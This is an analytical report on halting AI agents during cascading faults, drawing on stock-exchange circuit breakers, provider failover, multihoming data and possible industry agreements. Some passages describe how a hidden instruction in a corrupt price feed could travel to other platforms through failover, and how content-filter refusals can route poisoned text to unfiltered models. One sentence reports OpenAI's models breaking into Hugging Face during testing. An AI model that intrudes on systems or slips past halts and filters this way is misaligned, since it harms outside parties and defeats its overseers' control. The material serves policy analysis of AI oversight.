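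OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's new arrangements. According to 日本時事新聞, a central system called the Control Room can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the computers that run the models, so researchers don't need to have written a stop function into their own programs. If the Control Room fails, output from the most advanced models also stops.

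These events show that a leading company will stop valuable work without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI bore the delays itself, while outsiders whose systems its agents might have entered shared the benefit. That counts against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible.

However, the pauses stopped training, evaluation and research agents, while service to customers continued. An unreleased research model has no customers, so OpenAI did not have to accept losing any, which is the loss that matters most in the argument about damping. The dangerous agents were also OpenAI's own, and the company was already associated with the trouble. In a cascade, a fault that began elsewhere might force a platform to stop agents that were working normally for paying customers.

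During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring for protection. After release, according to 日本時事新聞, it relies more on the model's good behaviour, software that blocks dangerous requests, and investigations afterwards. These measures interrupt ordinary customers much less than a halt would and may be enough to stop a recognisable attack. But OpenAI's investigators can compare only the accounts on its own service, so they may miss a fault whose signs are scattered across several platforms.

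OpenAI does not treat voluntary restraint as sufficient for pacing. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures that "shift incentives", alongside collective action by the leading laboratories. This request is only weak evidence that private motives fall short, because a company may have commercial reasons to want rules that also bind its rivals. It also does not concern halts of customers' agents.

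### Agents that already hold back

Even if platforms damp too little, agents may be too cautious, in which case more damping would waste useful capacity. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. In their simulation, 16 agents each have one job and four rounds to finish it. Each round, an agent can send its job to server A or server B, or wait. B can handle two jobs a round throughout. A is down for two rounds, then recovers and can handle six jobs a round. All the agents read a status report that is two rounds out of date, so it still shows A as down after A has recovered.

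To find out whether agents would try server A, the researchers sent every job to server B for the first two rounds and then let the 12 agents with unfinished jobs choose. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Agents given the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules never chose A in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then added a 69-word note explaining that A might recover. The note had almost no effect when agents got a short status report, but when they got a more detailed report that gave a separate time for each server's reading, 58% of Luna's choices and 99% of Haiku's went to A.

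A further test began with nine unfinished jobs and one round left. Each agent saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. If $m$ agents choose A and $b$ choose B, the number of jobs completed is

$$\min(m,6) + \min(b,2).$$

Sending seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs, while sending all nine to A would complete only six. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most requests to B and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Agents choosing independently could average at most 7.40 jobs, which would require each to choose A about 74% of the time.

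Because the agents received identical information, they tended to make the same choice. When the researchers gave each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.38 and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. Luna and Haiku still sent almost everything to A. In a separate test, giving all nine Sol agents the same number lowered their average to 5.12, because whole groups sometimes switched to B together.

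Some agents were too cautious and never tried the recovered server. Others all rushed to A, which also left capacity unused. Both results suggest that a halt could disrupt work for longer than it officially lasts, because agents may stay away from a service after it reopens, then return all at once when they learn that it is working. A platform could reduce the rush by restarting agents at different times. The rush also does no harm when there is enough slack. Luna and Haiku completed everything when the researchers left only six jobs unfinished or allowed one more round.

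These extra costs would raise $c$, the cost of another minute of halting, in the formula for the best length of a halt. The best halt would then be shorter than it first appears, but a platform counting only its own benefit would still halt for less time than that. The experiments had no competing platforms, no spreading fault, and nobody deciding whether to stop the agents. The agents also showed a particular kind of caution, and an agent that avoids a server because a report lists it as down may still pass on a poisoned summary.

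## What happened when one stock exchange paused and others did not

Whether halting alone helps depends largely on leakage, and in the four-platform example society broke even at 60% leakage. The best measurements of how activity responds to a pause come from stock exchanges, because several exchanges trade the same shares, one sometimes pauses while the others stay open, and every trade is time-stamped. These pauses are comparable to damping rather than pacing because they interrupt a running service for minutes or hours.

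### The New York slowdown of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Most securities moved roughly with the market, but about 14% dropped more than 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. According to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), bids for shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds.

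The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a form of throttling for such moments, called liquidity replenishment points. When a stock's price moved far enough, the exchange stopped matching orders in it automatically and switched to a slower manual auction, which gave more buyers or sellers time to arrive. It still displayed a price, but nobody could trade at it immediately, and other exchanges and order-routing software could bypass the NYSE. Between 2:00 and 2:30, the mechanism slowed trading in more than 200 stocks for longer than a second. In the next half-hour it slowed about 1,000, while other exchanges kept trading the same stocks at full speed.

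In May, one of the regulators' working hypotheses was that this difference had made the crash worse. Sell orders that would have waited in New York might have gone to exchanges with fewer buyers, where each sale pushed the price down further. Others believed the slowdown had attracted buyers, who absorbed some of the selling. The staff left the question for further study. The agencies' final report of 30 September 2010 traced the start of the crash to a large automated sale of stock-index futures. The New York slowdown could still have deepened the fall in particular shares, but judging by the figures published in May, it probably did not cause most of the extreme prices.

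Exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades priced at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. None took place on the New York Stock Exchange, probably because of the slowdown. Nearly 83% of the affected securities did not trade there, so the slowdown could not have harmed them directly. Of the 3,277 securities listed mainly in New York, 56 (1.7%) had cancelled trades. Of the 2,946 listed on Nasdaq, which New York never slowed, 42 (1.4%) did. The gap would probably be wider if rerouting had been a major cause of extreme prices. The comparison is rough, because New York's companies are larger on average and their shares should normally hold up better.

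The New York exchange's share of all trades rose from 11.7% in the 20 minutes before 2:40 to 14.6% in the 20 minutes after, so traders did not abandon the exchange as a whole. Orders in the slowed stocks may still have gone elsewhere, since these figures include stocks that traded normally.

US rules also let an exchange stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Nasdaq stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, a separate exchange, at 2:37 that afternoon, and one of Nasdaq's sister exchanges did the same a minute later. This resembles failover between AI providers. The staff were still investigating whether these decisions had cut traders off from willing buyers, but they doubted that the effect was large because brokers could still send orders to Arca themselves.

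There was a much shorter pause in Chicago. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange there, reported that a contract tracking the S&P 500 share index fell 12.75 points in about half a second. At 2:45:28 New York time, an automatic rule paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then rallied by more than 40 points. CME Group had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked, but the regulators' staff also found that the price rebounded after the pause. Trading in individual shares did not settle straight away. More than two minutes later, Accenture fell to one cent, and most of the trades that exchanges cancelled took place between 2:45 and 2:55.

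The New York exchange had slowed trading on its own for years, and it retired the mechanism only when regulators brought in limits for the whole market. In a filing quoted in WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures*, it described the slowdowns as "a key selling point of the exchange" for investors and for the companies whose shares it listed. The exchange had an interest in praising its own product, but the filing is evidence that a firm can see commercial value in damping even when its rivals do not damp.

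### German shares while the main exchange paused

The evidence from May 2010 covers a single chaotic afternoon. Clapham and colleagues studied 2,337 pauses between January 2011 and September 2015 in the shares that made up the DAX30, an index of Germany's largest listed companies. These shares traded mainly on Xetra, the electronic system of the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse, but also on three rivals, Chi-X, Turquoise and Bats. Together, the four venues handled about 99% of trading in publicly visible orders.

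Only Xetra had a circuit breaker. When a share's price moved beyond a secret threshold, Xetra stopped continuous trading in that share and collected orders for two minutes plus a random period of up to 30 seconds. It then matched them in an auction at a single price. The three rivals rejected orders at prices far from the market but otherwise stayed open, so traders who did not want to wait could have traded there.

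Very few did. The table compares average trading during the pause with the 15 minutes before it.

| Measure | Before the pause | During the pause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover per minute on Xetra | €630,000 | €220,000 | −64% |
| Turnover per minute on the three rivals | €320,000 | €40,000 | −86% |
| Xetra's share of turnover | 66% | 79% | +13 points |
| Price volatility on the rivals | 0.091% | 0.058% | −36% |
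| Gap between buying and selling prices on the rivals | 0.10% | 0.41% | +309% |
| Value of orders close to the market price on the rivals | €290,000 | €50,000 | −82% |

There was no net leakage of trading to the rivals. Trading there fell by a larger proportion than on Xetra, and price swings became smaller. Xetra did not lose market share in the short run either. Its share over the next 15 minutes was 68%, slightly higher than before the pause. An earlier study by Gomber and colleagues also found no migration, using data from 2009, when the rivals were smaller.

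Clapham and colleagues attribute the result to the loss of information from Xetra's prices. Traders on Chi-X judged whether an offer was fair by looking at the latest price on Xetra. When that price disappeared, they had to guess, and the other party might know more, so it was safer to wait two minutes for the auction.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had another reason to stop. Many of them offer to trade on several venues, and after buying shares on Turquoise they may need to sell them on Xetra moments later. During the auction they could not sell there immediately, so they withdrew their offers from the rival venues, and trading on those venues became expensive for everyone else.

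To test this explanation, the researchers measured how far trading was spread across venues. If $\alpha_i$ is venue $i$'s share of turnover, the index is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}.$$

The index equals 4 if four venues have equal shares and 1 if one venue has all the trading. The average shares in the German data give about 2.0 before a pause and 1.5 during it. The index fell further where more orders were placed for each completed trade, a sign of high-frequency trading. The link was statistically significant in three of the four versions of the analysis. This supports the high-frequency trading explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers could not identify high-frequency traders directly.

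The index also fell further in shares whose trading was normally more dispersed. Clapham and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and take it as a sign that the main market matters even more when trading is divided. The result may be partly arithmetic. If trading on Xetra's rivals nearly disappears in every pause, the shift towards Xetra has to be larger in shares where the rivals normally have more of the trading.

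In the same analysis, trading also shifted less towards Xetra on days when pauses hit many shares, which is less comforting for anyone worried about cascades. The researchers suggest that traders find market-wide news easier to judge than a sudden jump in one company's price, and so depend less on the main exchange. The effect was small, but traders were somewhat more willing to use the open venues when the disturbance was widespread.

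The pattern extends beyond Germany. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the EU's securities regulator, covers 8,896 circuit-breaker events on European exchanges between April and December 2016. When the main exchange for a share paused, trading on the smaller "satellite" markets dropped drastically even though they were open, an effect the paper calls a "hidden" circuit breaker. Because the sample includes many exchanges with different rules, the German result is unlikely to be peculiar to Xetra. However, the researchers lacked data on how each circuit breaker was set, so they had to treat them all as alike.

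### American halts that traders worked around

In *The Over-the-Counter Market and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, Fabozzi and Ma (1988) studied shares that dealers could still trade elsewhere while the New York Stock Exchange had temporarily suspended them. Trading volume in the over-the-counter market fell, as it later did in Germany, but over-the-counter prices swung significantly more. The swings were mostly random and gave traders no opportunity for easy profit, so Fabozzi and Ma saw no case for forcing every market to halt at once.

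In *When a halt is not a halt* (2011), Chakrabarty, Corwin and Panayides studied mornings on which the New York Stock Exchange delayed opening trading in a stock because its buy and sell orders were too unequal. Trading on other venues rose significantly during the delay. This trading was expensive and volatile, but it was also informative. Orders on the other venues clustered around the price at which New York eventually opened, and this made trading smoother after the delay. Stopping every venue would have prevented the costly trades but also lost the information they provided.

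The clearest case of migration came on 8 July 2015, when a technical fault led the New York exchange to suspend all trading for 3 hours and 38 minutes. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After* (2016) shows that investors still traded $87.3 billion of New York-listed shares that day, well within the usual range for the year. Trading had not shifted to earlier or later hours, so most of what New York would have handled must have gone to other exchanges, much of it to Nasdaq. This was very high leakage by the standard of the four-platform example.

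Traders who moved to other exchanges paid only somewhat more. The average gap between buying and selling prices widened from 0.18% to 0.27% around the start of the suspension, far less than the fourfold increase in Germany. Smaller companies' shares became more expensive to trade, but no harder to trade in large quantities. Prices worsened less for the largest companies' shares, but fewer shares were available at the best price.

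New York's share of trading was also lower than usual after it reopened. It may have lost this business because of the suspension, but its share had already been below that of surrounding days before the suspension began. The SEC figures for the reopening cover only the last 50 minutes of that day's trading, so they cannot show whether any customers left for good.

### Why trading stopped in one case and moved in the other

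The paused exchange's dominance explains much of the difference. Xetra had about two-thirds of German trading, and traders elsewhere took their prices from it. By 2015 the New York exchange was no longer dominant in this way. Nasdaq offered the best available price for New York-listed shares more than 60% of the time, while New York alone offered it for only 7% to 11% of the day. When New York stopped trading, traders could still see what a share was worth. Clapham and colleagues expect that if European trading becomes dispersed enough, it will reach a "critical point" beyond which traders no longer agree on a main market. Exchanges might then need to coordinate their halts. Xetra's share of trading fell from 69% to 61.5% during the period they studied.

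An outage on Euronext, a group of European exchanges, provides separate evidence that one exchange's prices help others. Before the market opens, traders submit orders to Euronext and can see the price these imply. *Click First or Last?* used an interruption of this pre-opening session to show that the session improves pricing on a rival venue, even when no opening auction follows. The rival therefore gains information, not only the chance to trade on Euronext.

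But dominance cannot explain everything, because New York was the main market for the shares that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied, and trading elsewhere still rose. The kind of halt probably matters too. Xetra never stopped accepting orders, and traders knew they would get a price within about two and a half minutes. Traders had no such assurance when a New York opening was delayed, and in the 2015 suspension they had to wait most of the trading day. None of these studies varied the length or form of a halt while holding everything else constant, so they cannot show how much of the difference each factor explains.

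The reason for a halt also affects whether other venues should follow. In 1988, US regulators approved procedures that let the association overseeing off-exchange dealers halt trading in a share when its exchange had stopped trading it for important company news (FINRA, *Notice To Members 88-46*, 1988). News about a company matters wherever its shares trade, whereas a fault in one exchange's computers gives other exchanges no reason to close. The same distinction applies to AI platforms. If platform A halts because a widely used price feed is corrupt, platforms B and C should check their own agents, but if A has run out of computing capacity, its customers are better off when B and C stay open.

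Secrecy may have helped in Germany as well, because traders could not see the threshold approaching. In January 2016, China introduced public thresholds for its whole share market. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% stopped it for the day. The market hit both on the first day under the new rules. Three days later it closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that evening. Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors may have rushed to sell, as in Subrahmanyam's model. However, they also describe American research that compared shares with and without circuit breakers and found no such rush, so the case for secret thresholds is unsettled.

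### Whether AI platforms have a price-setting venue

German traders stopped using the venues that stayed open because people use a share's price in one place to judge what it is worth elsewhere. Most work that customers give to AI agents doesn't depend on a shared reference like this. A company can have an agent on platform B check a contract and judge the result without knowing what an agent on platform A would have produced.

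Rival exchanges also became much worse places to trade during the German pauses, because an exchange mostly offers access to other traders. An AI platform provides the service itself, so B's model works as well during A's halt as before it, as long as B has enough computing capacity for the new arrivals. If B lacks that capacity, slow responses and refused requests could discourage switching, as wide price gaps did in Germany. That would limit leakage, but it would also make the service worse for B's existing customers.

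Shared services come closer to Xetra's role. If the registry withdrew the corrupt price feed from the earlier example, agents that relied on it, whatever their platform, would have to wait, find another source or use old prices. The operator of a widely used tool might therefore cause a partial halt across the ecosystem without any agreement among platforms. The halt would affect only work that depended on the tool, and it would be weak if agents could easily switch to another.

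Some work also spans several platforms, as high-frequency trading spans several exchanges. A purchasing agent on B cannot finish negotiating with a supplier's agent on A while A is halted, so A's halt would slow activity on B. Customers could move self-contained tasks entirely to B, but this could spread the fault, since a customer who restarts a pricing job on B may give it the same corrupt data that caused A to stop.

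Exchange records give little support for the idea that others would heed a large platform's halt as a warning. When Xetra halted, German traders stopped because they had lost information they needed. American traders still had that information when New York halted in July 2015, and they carried on elsewhere. If an AI platform refused requests for self-contained work, its customers would probably also go elsewhere. The platform could move closer to the German arrangement by queuing requests and promising to process them within minutes, which would give customers a reason to wait. This would suit an agent that sorts invoices better than one that answers customers' questions, and the platform could make the promise only if it expected to find the fault quickly.

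## Whether AI customers move when a provider slows down

When an AI platform halts, how much work moves to other providers depends on how many of its customers have a second provider and how quickly they can switch to it.

### How many customers have a second provider

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for multihoming in data from OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models. For each model, OpenRouter lists the 20 public apps that used it most that week and how many tokens each consumed. Fradkin combined these lists to work out the mix of models used in four popular apps: the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, and the chat apps SillyTavern and Shapes Inc. All four used models from several companies. In both coding tools, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But each app has many users, and the same mix would appear if each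 user stuck to one model.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied individual firms' records from Microsoft's Azure cloud in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms gave more than 90% of their usage to a single model, so the paper concludes that they were mainly experimenting. Azure sold mostly OpenAI's models at the time. A firm that used two of them counted as using more than one model, while a firm that used one and also bought from Anthropic directly did not. The figures could therefore overstate or understate how many firms had a rival provider ready. Even a rarely used second provider could matter during a halt, because the customer has already connected to it.

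Fradkin also compared usage before and after three model launches in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but usage of rival models barely changed. Usage of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without a visible fall in usage of any comparable model, which suggests that they mostly attracted new usage rather than drawing customers from rivals.

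Newer data show leading models losing revenue share quickly, but this is compatible with the earlier finding because the market was growing so fast. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked OpenRouter sales from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical leading model version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and rivals' newer versions took about four fifths of the share it lost in its first year. Total revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start (39% less under another definition of a leading version). Rivals could take most of the share by winning new spending, even if existing customers spent almost as much as before on the old version.

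This decline is better evidence about pacing than about damping, because it indicates what a company could lose if it stopped releasing models while its rivals continued. Customers deciding whether to adopt a better model also have time to test it and adapt their software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual shift in response to a change in the available models. If every customer had to do this work after a halt began, very little activity would leak to other providers within an hour, but failover software lets customers do it in advance.

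### How a rate limit sends work to a rival

OpenRouter's guide to automatic failover explains how a request can survive a provider's refusal:

1. An agent's software asks OpenRouter for the model's next step, and the request includes the text the agent is working from.
2. OpenRouter passes the request to a provider, which has reached its limit and returns error 429, "Too Many Requests".
3. OpenRouter sends the same request to another company that hosts the same model. It does this by default.
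4. If every host of that model fails, OpenRouter tries the next model on a list that the customer wrote beforehand. The list can include rivals' models, but customers have to set it up themselves.
5. The answer returns to the agent, which carries on with its task. A field in the response names the model that produced it.

A refusal takes little time, so requests that one platform throttles can leak to another within seconds. Later requests may not try the throttled platform at all. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes a default rule that ranks hosts with significant outages in the last 30 seconds behind stable ones. Among stable hosts, one that charges a third of another's price is nine times as likely to be ranked first. How well a host monitors agents for faults does not affect its ranking.

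Some agent software can switch providers automatically. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, the documentation for the Hermes agent, describes a switch that keeps the conversation intact. In the registry example, that conversation would include the hidden instruction from the corrupt price feed. If platform A throttled the agent, the switch could carry that instruction to platform B, which the fault might not otherwise have reached.

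The backup model sometimes comes from the same provider. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the documentation for another routing program, gives an example in which requests that keep failing on one OpenAI model go to a second OpenAI model. The backup may also be the same model run by a different company. Demirer and colleagues note that customers can get Anthropic's Claude models from Anthropic itself or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic halted only its own service, OpenRouter's default settings could move requests to one of these cloud companies without changing the model.

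How a platform damps its agents affects how much traffic moves elsewhere. Error 429 can mean either a safety measure or a busy server, so routing software handles both the same way. A content filter can have a worse effect. If a filtered model rejects a request with a moderation error, OpenRouter can pass the request to the next model on the customer's list, and OpenRouter's guide suggests choosing an unfiltered model for that spot. Blocking the poisoned text could therefore send it to a model with weaker checks. A refusal written as an ordinary answer does not trigger failover.

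Slowing requests down should cause less leakage than refusing them. OpenRouter's *Uptime Optimization* says the service tracks response times as well as errors, so a slow host will still lose some traffic. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same downloadable models from day to day. Their estimates imply that when a host takes twice as long to start answering, it handles about 9% fewer tokens. The true response may be larger, because heavy demand also slows a host, which hides some of the effect. The estimate reflects ordinary variation in speed, and customers might respond differently to a long queue.

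This documentation shows that work can move to a rival's model within seconds, but not how many customers have listed one as a backup or how much work would move.

### What customers did during outages

OpenAI's outage of 10 June 2025 lasted more than ten hours and disrupted both ChatGPT and the interface that other companies' software uses, according to IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam*. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) reports that searches for the Chinese model DeepSeek rose 109% that day, to more than 2.1 million, while searches for Claude rose 95%. Many people evidently looked for a substitute, but the figures don't show how many used one. Some may only have wanted to know whether other services were down. Search data also don't include automatic failover, since routing software doesn't use a search engine to find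 a backup.

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT had overlapping outages, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, described as unusual. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 a.m. New York time, and OpenAI reported trouble at 10:43. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed its infrastructure, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that traffic from people leaving Claude had caused ChatGPT's failure.

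That day is a poor test of leakage because the obvious alternatives were failing too. It does show a limit on leakage, since customers can move only to a working provider with spare capacity. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", so a fault in one company's computing centre can affect other companies that use it. Nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause.

Capacity may also have been a problem in March 2026, when people left ChatGPT for a reason unrelated to its service. OpenAI had agreed to let US defence networks use its models, and a campaign called "QuitGPT" urged subscribers to cancel. Claude topped app store rankings and then had an outage for part of a morning. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the new users may have contributed to the outage.

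Deliberate limits would be better evidence than outages, because a platform chooses when to impose them. OpenAI stopped accepting new ChatGPT Pro subscriptions but left existing customers' agents running, so that case does not show whether customers move when a provider slows them down.

### Work that moves and customers who leave

A platform that halts could leak most of its activity to rivals and still lose few customers, because some software returns to the first-choice provider after it recovers. OpenRouter starts each new request at the top of the customer's list. If a rate-limit message includes the time when the limit ends, Nous Research's software avoids the provider only until then. A person who opens an account with a rival during an outage is more likely to stay with the rival.

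Monthly traffic figures show that AI users change providers in large numbers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* cites data from the analytics company Similarweb showing that Claude's share of visits to generative AI websites rose from 2.2% to 6.02% in a single month. ChatGPT's share fell from 76.4% to 52.7% in the year to May 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), an average of about two percentage points a month from all causes. Anyone who only compared ChatGPT's share before and after an outage would therefore attribute part of this longer decline to the outage. Website visits also mostly reflect people using chatbots, who may behave differently from companies running agents.

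### What keeps customers in place

Switching should be easiest when many companies host the same downloadable model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of 29 such hosts offered the DeepSeek-V3/R1 model family in the last quarter of 2025. But a backup host is useful only if it is available, accepts the format of the customer's requests, and can read a text as long as the task requires. In tests of 18 providers, an average of 12.2 supported a given model in OpenAI's request format and 3.6 supported it in Anthropic's, so an agent built for Anthropic's format would have far fewer backup hosts.

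When a request failed, some hosts also returned a success code with an empty reply. Routing software that relies on error codes would treat this as an answer and not try another host. Li and colleagues include employees of a company that runs a routing service, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ. Still, the differences they describe are specific enough for others to check.

Customers cannot judge a backup by its price either. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found almost no correlation between the prices and accuracy of hosts serving the same model (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Some cheap hosts were as accurate as the best one, while others were much less accurate. A customer that has not tested its backup may prefer to wait through a short halt.

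Once customers have working backups, many route for speed. Performance came first in 77.1% of the default routing settings that Li and colleagues observed, so a throttled host would probably lose traffic quickly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, found that demand responds only weakly to price and that many users will pay more for quality, capabilities or stability. These users may not leave for a cheaper rival, but those who pay for stability may be the least willing to accept repeated halts.

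Agents that run on a platform's own systems are harder to move than requests to a model. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) describes a purchasing agent whose developer has built connections to suppliers, routines for unusual orders, a set of permissions and a record of completed tasks. Another platform might not accept the permissions or trust the record. The developer would therefore lose part of its investment by leaving, which lets the original platform raise its fees.

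Xie models portability, meaning a developer's right to take some of this work elsewhere. Let $e$ be the developer's investment, $r$ the return on each unit that it could still earn after leaving, and $ke^2/2$ the cost of investing. If the platform takes everything above what the developer could earn elsewhere, the developer chooses $e$ to maximise

$$re - \frac{k}{2}e^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad e = \frac{r}{k}.$$

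Greater portability raises $r$, so developers build more. Because the platform also benefits from what they build, it may choose to let them leave more easily. In Xie's numerical example, the platform earns the most at 42% of full portability, where developers invest about twice as much as they would with no portability.

A platform that makes this choice makes it easier for customers to leave if they tire of its halts. Portability would probably increase the loss of later business more than it increases leakage, because another platform needs time to check an agent's records and permissions. Xie identifies a reason for customers to stay, but the model includes no halts and uses no data on switching, so it doesn't measure how strong that reason is.

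### Models that no provider can throttle

Anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloadable model. Such models accounted for about a quarter of OpenRouter usage in December 2025, and more than 20 companies hosted some of them, according to Demirer and colleagues. Each host can throttle its own service, but customers' requests can then go to another host. If a company runs the model on its own machines, no provider can slow its agents.

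Models that customers run themselves weaken even a halt that every platform joins. Some customers could keep a downloaded model as a backup and switch to it when the platforms stop, which would be leakage. They would need spare hardware and a model good enough for the task. Other companies already run all their agents on their own machines. Their activity would not count as leakage, because no platform had halted it, but their agents could keep spreading the fault.

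Withdrawing the corrupt price feed from its registry would cut off these agents too, but it would not remove a hidden instruction they had already received. The OpenRouter and Azure data exclude models running on customers' own machines, so they cannot show how much activity would escape a joint halt this way.

### How to measure leakage

No study has yet measured leakage while an AI platform was damping its customers' agents. To do so, researchers would compare the work that platform A lost during a halt with the extra work that appeared elsewhere. Let $Y_A$ be the number of tasks A completed during the halt and $\hat{Y}_A$ the number it would normally have completed. Let $Y_j$ and $\hat{Y}_j$ be the same figures for each other provider $j$. Then

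$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\sum_j \left(Y_j - \hat{Y}_j\right)}{\hat{Y}_A - Y_A}.$$

Suppose A would normally complete 100,000 tasks in an hour but completes 20,000 during a halt, while other providers complete 48,000 more than usual. Leakage is then 48,000 divided by A's shortfall of 80,000, or 60%, the level at which a lone halt stopped benefiting society in the four-platform example. Researchers should count completed tasks instead of requests, because software may send the same request several times before it succeeds. They would also need to know whether the fault moved with the work.

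A routing service is well placed to collect these figures because it handles both the refused request and its replacement. Researchers could estimate normal activity from the same hour in earlier weeks and from customers who never use A. However, people who use a routing service can switch more easily than most customers. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenRouter's customers don't include large enterprises with negotiated contracts. Such enterprises probably change models more slowly, so leakage would probably be higher among OpenRouter customers than among platform customers in general.

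Outages that affect only one provider could give a first estimate of how many customers move. But customers rarely know when an outage will end, and they have less reason to move during a planned halt that they expect to last ten minutes. An experiment would be more informative. With customers' consent, a platform could throttle a randomly chosen 1% of accounts for ten minutes while a routing service recorded where their work went.

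The same experiment could measure how much business the platform loses later. Long-term changes in the market would affect throttled and unthrottled accounts alike, so a later difference in their spending would come from the throttling. If customers adjust at the speed Zhang and colleagues estimate, about four fifths of the eventual difference would appear within three months. But rivals could easily absorb the work of 1% of a platform's accounts, so the experiment would overstate how much work could move if the whole platform halted and its rivals ran short of computing capacity.

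## Agreements among AI companies to slow down together

In the four-platform example, each platform gained 12 when all four halted and nothing when none did. An agreement to halt together could secure the better result. Most agreements AI companies have discussed concern pacing, but platforms could also agree on when to stop their customers' agents.

### Why companies might act faster than a regulator

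The best argument for leaving this to the industry is speed. Platform A could see in its own records that its agents were calling the corrupt price feed and passing on the hidden instruction, probably well before a regulator heard about it. A platform can also stop agents quickly. OpenAI, for example, designed its Control Room to stop a research job within 35 seconds. An official would first have to gather evidence from several companies.

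Companies could also agree in advance, by contract, on a shared trigger for slowing down and put a matching clause in every customer's contract. Customers would then know that their agents might stop, and no member could attract them by promising uninterrupted service. The clause would also protect platforms from some claims for compensation. After a false alarm, the companies could change the trigger within days, whereas amending a law could take years.

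Some AI leaders want the industry to act on pacing before government does. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wants laboratories to design ways to coordinate before the US government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The case for acting before government does is stronger for damping, because a cascade could spread within hours.

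However, the company running the agents doesn't always notice first. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Since OpenAI had the records that explained the break-in, an agreement would have to cover sharing alerts as well as halting.

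### What the agreement would have to settle

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the pace of AI development, explains that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for lifting it, someone to adjudicate, and a way for companies to verify that the others have stopped. It also needs a penalty, since verification achieves little if a company can break its promise without consequence. A joint halt of deployed agents would need the same five things.

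Every platform must be able to measure the trigger in the same way. A trigger such as "three platforms report the same corrupt tool response within ten minutes" would leave much less room for argument than "unusual activity", which would let each platform decide for itself whether the agreement applied. A precise trigger may also make companies more willing to take part. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites experiments based on climate cooperation, in which a group has to contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when the players were unsure where the danger point lay, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

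Without a rule for resuming, each platform would be tempted to reopen early to pick up customers still waiting elsewhere. The halt could expire after 15 minutes unless new reports of the fault extended it, and platforms could then restart their agents in groups to avoid a rush.

An auditor could check compliance with a halt by sending test jobs from ordinary accounts on every platform during the halt. These jobs would not show whether a platform had quietly exempted its largest customers, so the auditor would also need to inspect the platform's records afterwards.

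As a penalty, Mengesha suggests bonds or insurance that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when events reached its declared trigger. Disputes would have to wait until the event was over, because the fault could spread during an hour of argument about whether to halt. A neutral panel could then decide whether the trigger had been valid and whether anyone owed compensation for a false alarm.

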